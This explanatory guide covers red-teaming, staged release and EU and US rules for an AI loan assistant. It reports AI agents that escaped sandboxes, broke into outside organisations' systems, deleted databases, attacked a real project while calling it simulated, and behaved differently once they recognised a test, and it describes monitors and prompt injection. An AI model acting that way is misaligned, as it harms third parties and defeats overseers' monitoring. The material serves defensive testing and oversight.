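According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Irregular blamed the shared name partly on human oversight, but also said that the real website was not widely known and that someone can register a name after a test is designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that these are three different causes. Irregular's plan to recheck its tests continually would help only with the last. He adds that Irregular's postmortem gives no dates for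 the repairs and names no one responsible for them, so outsiders can't check whether Irregular has made them.

Anthropic's remedies are more specific. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to do the following:

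- Block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test starts.
- Confirm that the task is solvable.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor each run live and end it if the model leaves the scope.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably have caught the behaviour in these incidents. But a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

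### How much of this applies to an ordinary enterprise

Unlike the systems in these tests, the lender's assistant uses a released model with the supplier's safeguards on, can't write or run programs, and isn't asked to hack anything. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Anthropic thinks the misconduct it found is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic sell these models and have an interest in saying that ordinary use is safer, but an agent told to break into something is more likely to break into the wrong thing than one that isn't.

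A hundredfold reduction can still leave a few cases. Suppose a model went out of bounds in 20% of runs without safeguards and 0.2% with them. In the lender's 2,000 planned overnight attempts, the model would go out of bounds about four times. The lender's real rate is probably much lower because its attempts don't involve hacking tasks, but nobody has measured it.

Agents can also exceed their limits during ordinary work. OpenAI describes a model that was given the research task of training a small language model efficiently and got past its sandbox to post the results on a public website. The agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS were doing routine programming.

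Human error is the part of these failures that an enterprise most clearly shares with AISI and the AI companies. Misconfigurations are common even among specialists. When AISI set several AI models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, every one of them found something worth fixing. Anthropic also found misconfigured sandboxes in its internal tests, though none had led to damage outside. A lender with two engineers has probably made similar mistakes, so it should trust a check that tries to reach the real bank more than a diagram that shows no connection.

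OpenAI found weaknesses in services like the separate machine that stores the lender's logs. That machine should accept logs and do nothing else, and it shouldn't have an internet connection of its own.

If the lender hires an outside firm that brings its own test environment, the contract should name the person who checks that the environment is closed before each test. Anthropic and Irregular each had the chance to check, but neither knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records. The contract should also say how soon the firm must report a problem, including to any outsider harmed.

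The lender should also change its prompt. The previous section considered telling the assistant "you are in a test, so never contact the real bank". The instruction not to contact the bank is useful, but the claim about being in a test resembles what Claude was told. If the test environment turned out to be connected to the real bank, the assistant might treat the bank as part of the test. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies when the configuration is wrong. The lender could write "contact only the services on this list" and leave out the word "test".

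The assistant also needs a permitted way to give up. Impossible tasks played a part in the incidents at both AISI and OpenAI, and in Anthropic's January incident the model broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. At the lender, a payment simulator that returns errors all night could put the assistant in a similar position. The assistant should be able to mark an application "refer to an officer" and stop, and the testers should count this as a correct result.

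A company that never tests an agent can still be harmed by another organisation's test. Claude got into the organisations it attacked mostly through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords and pages that required no login. CodeWall's agent reached McKinsey's database through the same kinds of weakness, and the lender's public upload page could have them too. The lender should find out whether its staff would notice a break-in there, because at least two of the three companies in Anthropic's July report learned of their break-ins only when Anthropic contacted them.

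## When may a tested capability move into production?

A tested capability may move into production one step at a time if the owner has worked out how much harm it could do at each step and can bear that harm. The lender's 2,000 clean attempts don't justify going straight to general use, because they show only that a few testers and a program couldn't get a bad loan from a copy of the system using applications they had written themselves.

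### What isolation leaves out

Real applicants submit documents that the testers did not think to invent, and they change their behaviour when the system changes. Once people learn that loans of up to €500 arrive within minutes, someone who needs €2,000 may apply four times. No invented applicant would do that, because the test environment pays out no real money. Other companies' systems may react too. The lender's bank could mistake twenty quick payments to new accounts for theft and freeze the lender's account.

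OpenAI has measured a gap of this kind for its chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a newer model write another. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the rates with those after the model's release. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the forecasts broadly followed the real rates. But one kind, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live system. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

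Overall, the forecasts for the newest model were no more accurate than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor, although they were usually better for behaviours that changed a lot. The researchers also excluded conversations with file attachments. The lender works almost entirely from attached files, so it can use the method but shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

### When a model recognises a test

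In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. They used o3, an OpenAI model whose written reasoning sometimes included remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that o3 broke rules covertly more often when the researchers removed such remarks from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted them. The effect was clear but partial, perhaps because deleting a remark doesn't remove whatever led the model to make it.

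Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced the remarks through o3's training. During one part of that training, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test responses containing the remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training hadn't included such tests. OpenAI had not intended to teach the model to look for tests.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used the internal activity of six openly available models to distinguish test questions from real conversations, and did so well above chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did contain one. Part of the signal may come from differences in style between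 benchmark questions and ordinary chats. Still, logs in which the assistant never mentions being tested give the lender little assurance that it didn't recognise the test.

Most models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well when asked directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge 746 transcripts. Given one test and one real transcript at random, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

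Evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is more mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. But *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values skew their answers, found that the skew shrank greatly in almost all the models tested when each prompt began by announcing a test. This is another reason to keep the word "test" out of the lender's prompts, although that skew is not the same as refusing loans to people with certain names.

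Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project. They recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet the more of this information about the maintainer it had, the more often it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person.

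The lender should therefore test the assistant with a suspicious loan, not just ask whether it would pay one. If the assistant makes a bad payment in isolation, nobody should dismiss the result on the grounds that it could tell the money wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's output has described its surroundings as simulated.

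More realistic tests help. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated coding assistant and gave it tasks copied from real use. The best model they tried could tell the simulation from real use only 62% of the time. But models still recognised the scenarios that tempted them to sabotage research, because the task looked suspicious. The lender has an advantage, since a fraudulent loan application is meant to look like an ordinary one. The lender can show the model pairs of applications, one real and one invented, and ask which is the test. If the model is right much more than half the time, the invented applications need to be more realistic.

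Williams and colleagues' results suggest that replaying real inputs works even better. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones.

### From shadow mode to general use

The first step is shadow mode, which logs the assistant's payment orders and letters without sending them. Officers continue to make decisions as before. Each officer should decide before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Otherwise, comparing the two will mostly measure how often officers agree with what they have just read.

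Shadow mode shows how the assistant handles real documents, but not how applicants react to instant payments, and it still needs a simulator in place of the payment service. Williams and colleagues faced the same problem with agents and used another model to imitate the tools' replies. With access to past conversations, files and tool records, that model imitated the replies so well that a model asked to pick the real run was right only about half the time.

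Even reading real data can have side effects. A second query to the credit bureau might show up on an applicant's credit file, so the shadow copy should reuse the record the live system has already fetched.

Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a week and runs shadow mode for three weeks. If none of the 3,000 cases produces a wrongful payment order, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.1%. That limit applies only to applications like those the assistant has seen. The lender expects about 500 doctored applications a year, so three weeks would include roughly 29. Even if the assistant resists all of them, fraudsters could still succeed up to about 10% of the time, and a new trick may not have appeared during those weeks.

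The next step is human approval of each action. The assistant prepares a real payment, and the payment service carries it out only after an officer approves it. This is the first test of how the assistant handles the real service's delays and errors, but it can miss rare faults. If the service loses one confirmation in a thousand, 500 payments have only a 39% chance of revealing the fault. This step also does not show what the assistant would do without an officer to stop it.

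After that, the assistant pays out some loans without human review, under a spending cap, so the lender can see what applicants do when nobody is checking. Choosing randomly among requests for up to €500 would teach the lender more than starting with loyal customers who have always repaid, because they are the least likely to cheat. A small group still can't show how the assistant would handle an attack by people who are waiting for the limit to rise.

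The assistant handles every kind of applicant and the full volume of work only once it is in general use. Mistakes can also do the most harm at that stage, so the lender should raise the limit gradually.

The assistant's instructions shouldn't mention which step it is in. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model that behaves well mainly because it believes it is being monitored may misbehave when it believes it isn't. An assistant told that an officer will check each payment could be less careful, or more careful, than one told that nobody will.

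### The lender's release plan

This plan covers payments only, because refusal letters need a plan of their own.

| Step | Entry condition | Measure | Stopping rule | Who decides on entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: 3,000 applications | The isolated tests are complete, and the shadow copy can't reach the bank or send letters | Payment orders that break the lending policy | One such order pauses the step until the lender knows the cause | Head of security |
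| Approval of each payment: 500 payments | 3,000 shadow cases without a wrongful payment order | Duplicate or misdirected payments, and the share of planted errors that officers catch | One duplicate or misdirected payment, or officers missing more than one planted error in ten | Chief risk officer |
| Small group: up to €500 a loan and €10,000 a day, for 90 days | 500 correct payments, and no open critical finding about payments | Wrongful payments, missed first instalments, and repeat applications by one person | Payments stop at the daily cap. One payment caused by planted text, or two other wrongful payments in a week, brings back officer approval | Chair of the risk committee |
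| General use: the limit rises in stages, first to €1,000 | 90 days without triggering the stopping rule, and a new red-team test at the higher limit | The same, plus monthly refusal rates for different groups | The same, with a new daily cap for each limit | Chief executive |

Anyone on duty may stop a step, but only the person named for that step may start or restart it. The head of lending, who has promised the service by Christmas, is not named for any step. If the lender fixes a fault during shadow mode, the count of cases goes back to zero, because the earlier cases were run on the system before the fix.

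The third step lasts 90 days partly because borrowers who never meant to repay look like everyone else until their first instalment is due. The cap also slows learning, because it limits the assistant to at most 20 payments of €500 a day, or 1,800 in 90 days. If it wrongly pays 0.2% of them, the lender loses about €1,800, which is a reasonable price for the information.

The lender currently checks payments once a week, and in that time the cap would allow a loss of €70,000. The lender defines any loss above €50,000 as critical. It should therefore check payments every working day during this step, which limits the loss over an ordinary weekend to €30,000.

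### Open findings and who may accept a risk

Few systems reach a release decision with every finding fixed. Suppose that further testing has left the lender with three:

- When testers switch the filter off, planted text sometimes leads to a wrongful payment. With the filter on, it hasn't worked yet.
- The assistant occasionally opens another applicant's credit record, though nothing from it has appeared in a letter.
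- The assistant refuses applications slightly more often under some names, with a gap of 1 percentage point.

A finding should block the step where it could cause harm, but not necessarily earlier steps. The planted text can't cause a loss in shadow mode, but the finding should block unsupervised payments because the filter is the only barrier between the applicant and the money, and EchoLeak got past three safeguards. A simple software check, such as comparing each payout account with the one the applicant gave before uploading any documents, would add a second barrier.

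The lender can probably fix the second finding by letting the assistant open only the record for the current application. It should do this before shadow mode, which uses real people's records.

The third finding needs prompt attention whether or not the lender releases the new capability. The gap is below the lender's 3-point threshold, but officers already read the assistant's recommendations every day, so it may be harming applicants now. Shadow mode can help measure the gap, because the lender can run each real application a second time with only the name changed.

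Whoever accepts a remaining risk should have authority over the money at stake and shouldn't gain personally from the launch. At the lender, the chief risk officer might accept possible losses of up to €50,000, while the board decides on anything larger. The record should state the finding, the largest plausible loss, the control that limits it and the date the acceptance expires. Without that date, a temporary exception can easily stay in force after everyone who remembers the reason for it has left.

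This works for the lender's own losses but much less well for harm to applicants, because nobody at the lender can accept a risk on their behalf. The lender should remove that harm where it can. Where some risk remains, the lender could show the decision to the debt adviser who reviewed the scope and make it easy for applicants to have a person reconsider their case.

### Changes that require a new test

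| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | All saved attacks and honest applications, then a search for new attacks and another period in shadow mode |
| Tool | The assistant can now change repayment dates | The new tool in isolation, alone and combined with the existing tools |
| Data source | The assistant starts reading brokers' emails | Planted instructions from the new authors, and leaks of the new data |
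| Permission | The payment limit rises from €500 to €1,000 | Attacks that failed only because of the old limit, and every severity rating that assumed it |

Edits to the system prompt or a filter also belong on the list because they can undo an earlier fix. Correcting a typo in the system prompt might need only one night of automated tests instead of another ten days of red teaming, but a tool that moves money needs the whole sequence from isolation onwards.

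Switching suppliers doesn't remove the need for any of this. Zhu and Yang found that changing model families didn't eliminate the risk of an attacker redirecting an agent.

### Turning past attacks into regression tests

A regression test checks that a change hasn't brought back an old fault. To make one from the doctored bank statement, the lender saves the document, the state of the records before the attack, and a program that looks for a payment order in the simulator's log.

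Because a language model's answers vary, running a saved attack once isn't enough. The number of runs should depend on how often the attack used to succeed. If it succeeded 20% of the time and the fault returns at full strength, 14 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it succeeded 5% of the time, the lender needs 59 runs for the same chance. Thirty saved attacks with a 5% success rate would take 1,770 runs, which is close to the size of the original exercise but needs almost no human work.

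A saved attack may fail after a model change only because the new model reacts differently to that wording. Chen and colleagues' replayed attacks rarely worked until a program revised them. The lender should therefore store several versions of each attack and use its automated attacker to produce new ones. The retests should also include honest applications, as in the isolated tests.

Past attacks can also help protect the live system. Zhu and Yang built a monitor that compares an agent's steps with dangerous sequences found in red teaming and intervenes when they start to look similar. In their simulated offices, it cut the success rate of every attack method they tried to nearly zero, and the agents could still do their ordinary work. The lender would need to adapt the monitor to check details such as the account number, because an honest loan and a fraudulent one can involve the same tools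 in the same order. A fraudster with a new method might still get past it.

### When approvers stop reading

One objection to the plan is that officers may come to approve payments without checking them. An officer who reviews 50 payments a day, of which 0.2% are wrong, will see one wrong payment every ten working days on average.

Poor reviews can also cost more than they save. On the figures used earlier, scattered errors would cost the lender €80,000 over 5,000 unsupervised payments. Officers who catch only 30% of these errors prevent €24,000 of that loss, while their reviews cost €100,000.

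The lender can have officers review fewer payments and give each one more time. During the approval step they have to see every payment, but afterwards software could send them only loans above the limit, payments to a recently changed account and repeat applications by the same person. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security methods for agents, also describes agents that ask for human confirmation when their confidence drops. That may catch cases where the assistant is confused, but a successful prompt injection could leave it confident, so low confidence shouldn't be the only trigger for review.

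The lender can also plant errors in the queue, as suggested for the red-team exercise. One a day would give each officer something to find and produce 20 results per officer after four weeks. An officer who catches all 20 could still be missing 14% of errors, so it makes sense to pool the whole team's results. The software must cancel every planted payment, even if the officer approves it. The errors should come from the red team's more convincing applications, because officers can learn to recognise tests too.

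Officers should read the applicant's documents before the assistant's reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments, and a well-written explanation of a bad loan may persuade an officer more than no explanation would.

How quickly officers lose attention probably varies with the person, the screen and the time of day, so the lender has to measure it. If officers keep missing planted errors, the lender should stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

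### When the supplier changes the model

The supplier may change the model soon after the lender tests it, and the test results may then no longer apply. To reduce this risk, the lender can ask for a contract that provides a fixed version, 30 days' notice of any change and a period in which both the old and new versions remain available. The lender's software can also check the version label on each reply and require officer approval for all payments if the label changes.

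A model's behaviour may change even when its label doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than it did between that model and the next, though the largest shifts came with new models. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those periods, and users' requests may have changed, so the variation doesn't prove that the models themselves had changed. Whatever the cause, a customer's measurements from last month may be out of date.

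The lender can check for this every night. Suppose it tests the assistant on the same 200 invented applications from self-employed people, whose income the assistant misreads 5% of the time. The assistant will make 10 errors on an average night. An alarm set to go off at 18 or more errors will go off falsely about once every three months. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the alarm has a 72% chance of going off on the first night and a 92% chance within two nights, assuming the errors are independent. Smaller changes will take longer to notice.

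A model may recognise a nightly check, like any other test, and behave differently during it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a more elaborate tool for detecting changes in a model's behaviour, but still calls recognition of tests "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". The lender should therefore also have officers recheck a random sample of real decisions each week.

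When the supplier retires the old version, the lender must test the new one quickly or go back to having officers approve every payment. Handling 1,000 applications a week takes four full-time officers, each handling 50 a day. If the lender lets them go after a good first quarter, it will have nobody to take over the approvals.

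## What do laws and standards require?

The EU AI Act requires companies to test high-risk AI systems, but it requires adversarial testing only for the most capable general-purpose models. It doesn't require a red team for every high-risk system, though people often merge the two duties and claim that it does. Still, the lender would find it hard to prove that its assistant is secure without letting somebody attack it.

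### Three testing duties in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, requires a continuous risk management process to find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The process must cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as normal use. The provider (the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service) must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The lender's limit of 3 percentage points on the gap in refusals between groups could be one of these thresholds, because the lender set it before testing began.

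Article 9 doesn't mention red teaming, and the lender could do much of this testing with a benchmark. The article also covers less than the lender's own scope. The lender ranked a payment to a fraudster first among harms, but such a payment mostly costs the lender money. Unfair refusals and leaked credit records harm applicants, so they matter more under Article 9.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of unexpected output from non-adversarial ones, such as real inputs that differ from the data used in development. A doctored bank statement would be adversarial, unlike a payslip photographed in bad light. The European Commission's *Article 15* covers both by requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to resist outsiders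 who try to alter their outputs by exploiting their vulnerabilities. "Where appropriate", the provider also needs measures against inputs designed to make the model err.

Of the three articles, only Article 55 mentions adversarial testing. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the Union. Their providers must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that providers should evaluate models, particularly before their first release, and may use internal or independent testers.

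The lender's supplier may have this duty, but the lender doesn't acquire it by renting the model. The supplier's tests don't replace the lender's, because they are meant to find dangers on the scale of the whole Union, not a single bad €8,000 loan.

The Act does not make red teaming compulsory for every high-risk system. But an inspector could ask how a lender knows that text planted in a statement can't change a decision. The lender could describe its filter and hand over the supplier's test results, but neither shows what happens when a doctored statement gets past the filter. Attacking an isolated copy of the system would show this directly. A village shop that scores five CVs a year could reasonably do much less, since Article 15 requires security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks.

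### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. It did not change the wording of Articles 9, 15 or 55.

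| Part of the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in operation in each member state, alone or shared | By 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit assessment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause in AI regulation. The General Data Protection Regulation already applies, and under it a company needs one of a few legal grounds to let software alone make a decision as serious as refusing a loan. The company must usually also let the applicant ask for a person to step in. Removing the loan officer therefore changes the lender's legal position now, even though the assistant's classification under the AI Act stays the same.

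The Omnibus also keeps an exemption for older systems. If the lender puts the assistant into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Rushing out the payment capability in November 2027 to qualify for the exemption would gain the lender little, because the next significant design change would end it, and the supplier's next model could well count as one. The lender would then need the test evidence it had skipped, with customers already depending on the service.

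### Who has to do the testing

The Act puts most testing duties on the provider. A deployer, a company that uses a system in its work, has lighter duties. The lender built its assistant around a rented model and uses it under its own name, so the lender is probably both provider and deployer. A bank that bought a finished credit-scoring product would normally be only a deployer.

As a provider, the lender would carry out the tests under Article 9, meet the security requirements of Article 15, write the technical documentation and monitor the system after release. For credit assessment, it may judge its own compliance. This is cheap, but it means no one independent has to look at the tests before launch.

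A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that uses the system to assess creditworthiness must also consider the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. These duties don't require the deployer to attack the system. But a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The bank might make such a modification if it let its scoring product release money automatically.

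The lender also needs its supplier's cooperation. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. The rule will apply to credit systems from December 2027, but the lender can ask for the same terms now. They could cover the fixed model version and the separate test account it wanted earlier.

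### Regulatory sandboxes and real-world tests

A company may not realize that its lawyers and engineers mean different things by "sandbox." The legal definition of an AI regulatory sandbox, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is a "controlled framework set up by a competent authority" for developing and testing innovative systems. Under Article 57, the company and the authority agree on a plan for a limited period before release, with appropriate safeguards.

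The lender could gain a good deal from joining a regulatory sandbox. The authority can explain how it reads the law, and a company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act. It still has to pay for any damage to third parties. The plan could require a simulated payment service, but the lender would have to build it. Article 57 also allows sandbox tests under real conditions, so an assistant in a sandbox could still be connected to a real bank account.

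Article 60 lets companies test high-risk systems on real people outside a regulatory sandbox. The Omnibus extended it from the uses in Annex III to many regulated products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the company needs a plan that covers the test's aims, methods, place, participants, duration and monitoring. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, a compliance summary, says that the market surveillance authority must approve the plan and that 30 days of silence count as approval unless national law requires an express decision. The company must also register the test. The Act limits the test to six months, with one possible six-month extension.

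Participants must normally give informed consent before the test. *Article 61* requires the company to tell them about the test's nature and aims and any inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Consent and reversibility protect participants, but they don't isolate the system. An officer can overturn a wrongful refusal, but reversing a decision won't recall a letter or recover money from a fraudster. If a participant's letter contains another applicant's credit record, the participant can't consent on that applicant's behalf. Asking for consent also weakens the test, because a fraudster who learns that staff are watching closely will probably wait.

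Article 2(8) of the Act, reproduced by ETO AGORA, exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Other EU law still applies. The lender can therefore run attacks with invented applicants in its virtual machine without asking the authority for approval under Article 60.

Shadow mode is harder to classify because the assistant processes real applications but the lender doesn't act on its decisions. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but not Article 60, so it isn't clear how strictly authorities will apply Article 60 before December 2027. The lender should ask the authority before the assistant processes its first real application.

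### DORA and attacks on live systems

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, seems to take the opposite approach to testing in isolation. Article 26 requires some of these firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests on the live production systems that support their critical or important functions. In such a test, a red team uses intelligence about the criminals or hostile states likely to attack the firm and copies their methods.

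The supervisor chooses which firms must test, mostly those whose failure could hurt the financial system, and these firms normally test at least every three years. A small consumer lender that isn't a bank or a payment institution may fall outside DORA altogether. But suppose a large bank ran the same assistant.

The detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025 require the active attack to last at least twelve weeks. A small control team inside the bank knows about it, but the defenders don't. The test is meant to show whether the defenders notice a capable intruder, how far the intruder gets and how well the bank responds. An isolated copy can't test this because it lacks the bank's staff doing their normal work and the forgotten accounts that have built up over the years.

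DORA requires the bank to control the risks that testing poses to its data, its services and other firms. If a supplier's systems are in scope, the bank must also secure the supplier's participation, so a test that reached the rented model would need more than the bank's own permission.

Testing every three years is also too infrequent for approving new capabilities. If the bank added a payment capability two months after one test, the next might be almost three years away, and the supplier could have replaced the model several times by then.

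DORA requires firms to test and approve changes to their systems in a controlled way, and its technical rules call for development and testing to be kept separate from production. A firm that does test in production must justify the test, limit its duration and have it approved.

The order for the bank is therefore the same one the lender has followed, with isolated tests first and then a staged release. Once the assistant is part of a critical function, a threat-led test can show whether anyone notices an intruder using the assistant to steal money.

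### Rules in the United States

The main federal rule on testing AI before use binds government agencies, not private companies. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued this rule, memorandum M-25-21, in April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

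Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks. If the agency can't examine the model or its data, it can query the model and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The agency must also assess the system's impact, monitor it, and arrange human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

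The memorandum requires testing but doesn't prescribe a red-team exercise. It would affect the lender only indirectly. If the lender sold its assistant to an agency that runs a loan programme, the agency would need test results and would find it hard to buy from a vendor without them.

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. As passed, it covered lending and required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company using a high-risk system also had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact. The law didn't require red teaming, but a company that found and fixed a violation through red teaming had a defence in court if it otherwise followed a recognised framework such as NIST's.

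In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the state's 2024 AI law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, to leave time to revise it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A lender with customers in Colorado should work from the current statute, because summaries of the 2024 version may describe duties that have since changed.

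NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It sorts the work into four functions:

- Govern: decide who is responsible and what risks the organisation will tolerate.
- Map: establish what the system is for and whom it could affect.
- Measure: test it, including its security, under conditions similar to those of its intended use.
- Manage: decide whether to go ahead, deal with the most serious risks and be able to switch the system off.

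The framework doesn't set pass marks. Two lenders could follow it even if one accepted a gap of 1 percentage point in refusals and the other accepted a gap of 5. NIST's 2024 companion profile for generative AI gives more specific suggestions, including red teaming. Contracts and state laws can give a voluntary framework legal weight, as Colorado's defence did.

### What to show an auditor

The auditor may be a financial supervisor, an agency's own inspector or a large customer. Each will want different evidence.

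| Regime | Who must show it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk system | Provider | A risk file, thresholds set before testing, dated and signed test reports, security measures, and reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
| AI Act, high-risk system | Deployer | Logs, trained overseers, records of monitoring and, for credit assessment, the fundamental rights assessment |
| AI Act, model with systemic risk | Model provider | Records of adversarial testing and of what the provider did about the results |
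| AI Act, real-world test | Provider | The approved plan, the registration, dated consents and proof that it can reverse decisions |
| DORA, threat-led test | Financial firms that the supervisor selects | A summary of findings, a repair plan and proof that the test followed the rules; the authority then issues an attestation |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency | Results of testing before deployment, an impact assessment and any waiver |
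| Colorado's law as passed in 2024 | Company using the system | A risk management programme and impact assessments; for the defence, proof that it found and fixed the violation |
| NIST framework | Nobody by law; whoever claims to follow it | Named owners, stated risk tolerance, test results and the decision to proceed |

The lender's scope, tool-call logs and release plan already provide much of this. Besides a result such as "2,000 attempts, no wrongful payments", most auditors would need the report to include the model version, the safeguards in use, the testers' instructions and the list of exclusions.

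An auditor can't tell from a finished report whether the lender set the limit of 3 percentage points before or after seeing the result. The lender can show that the limit came first by emailing the signed scope to its risk committee before the first test and keeping the email.
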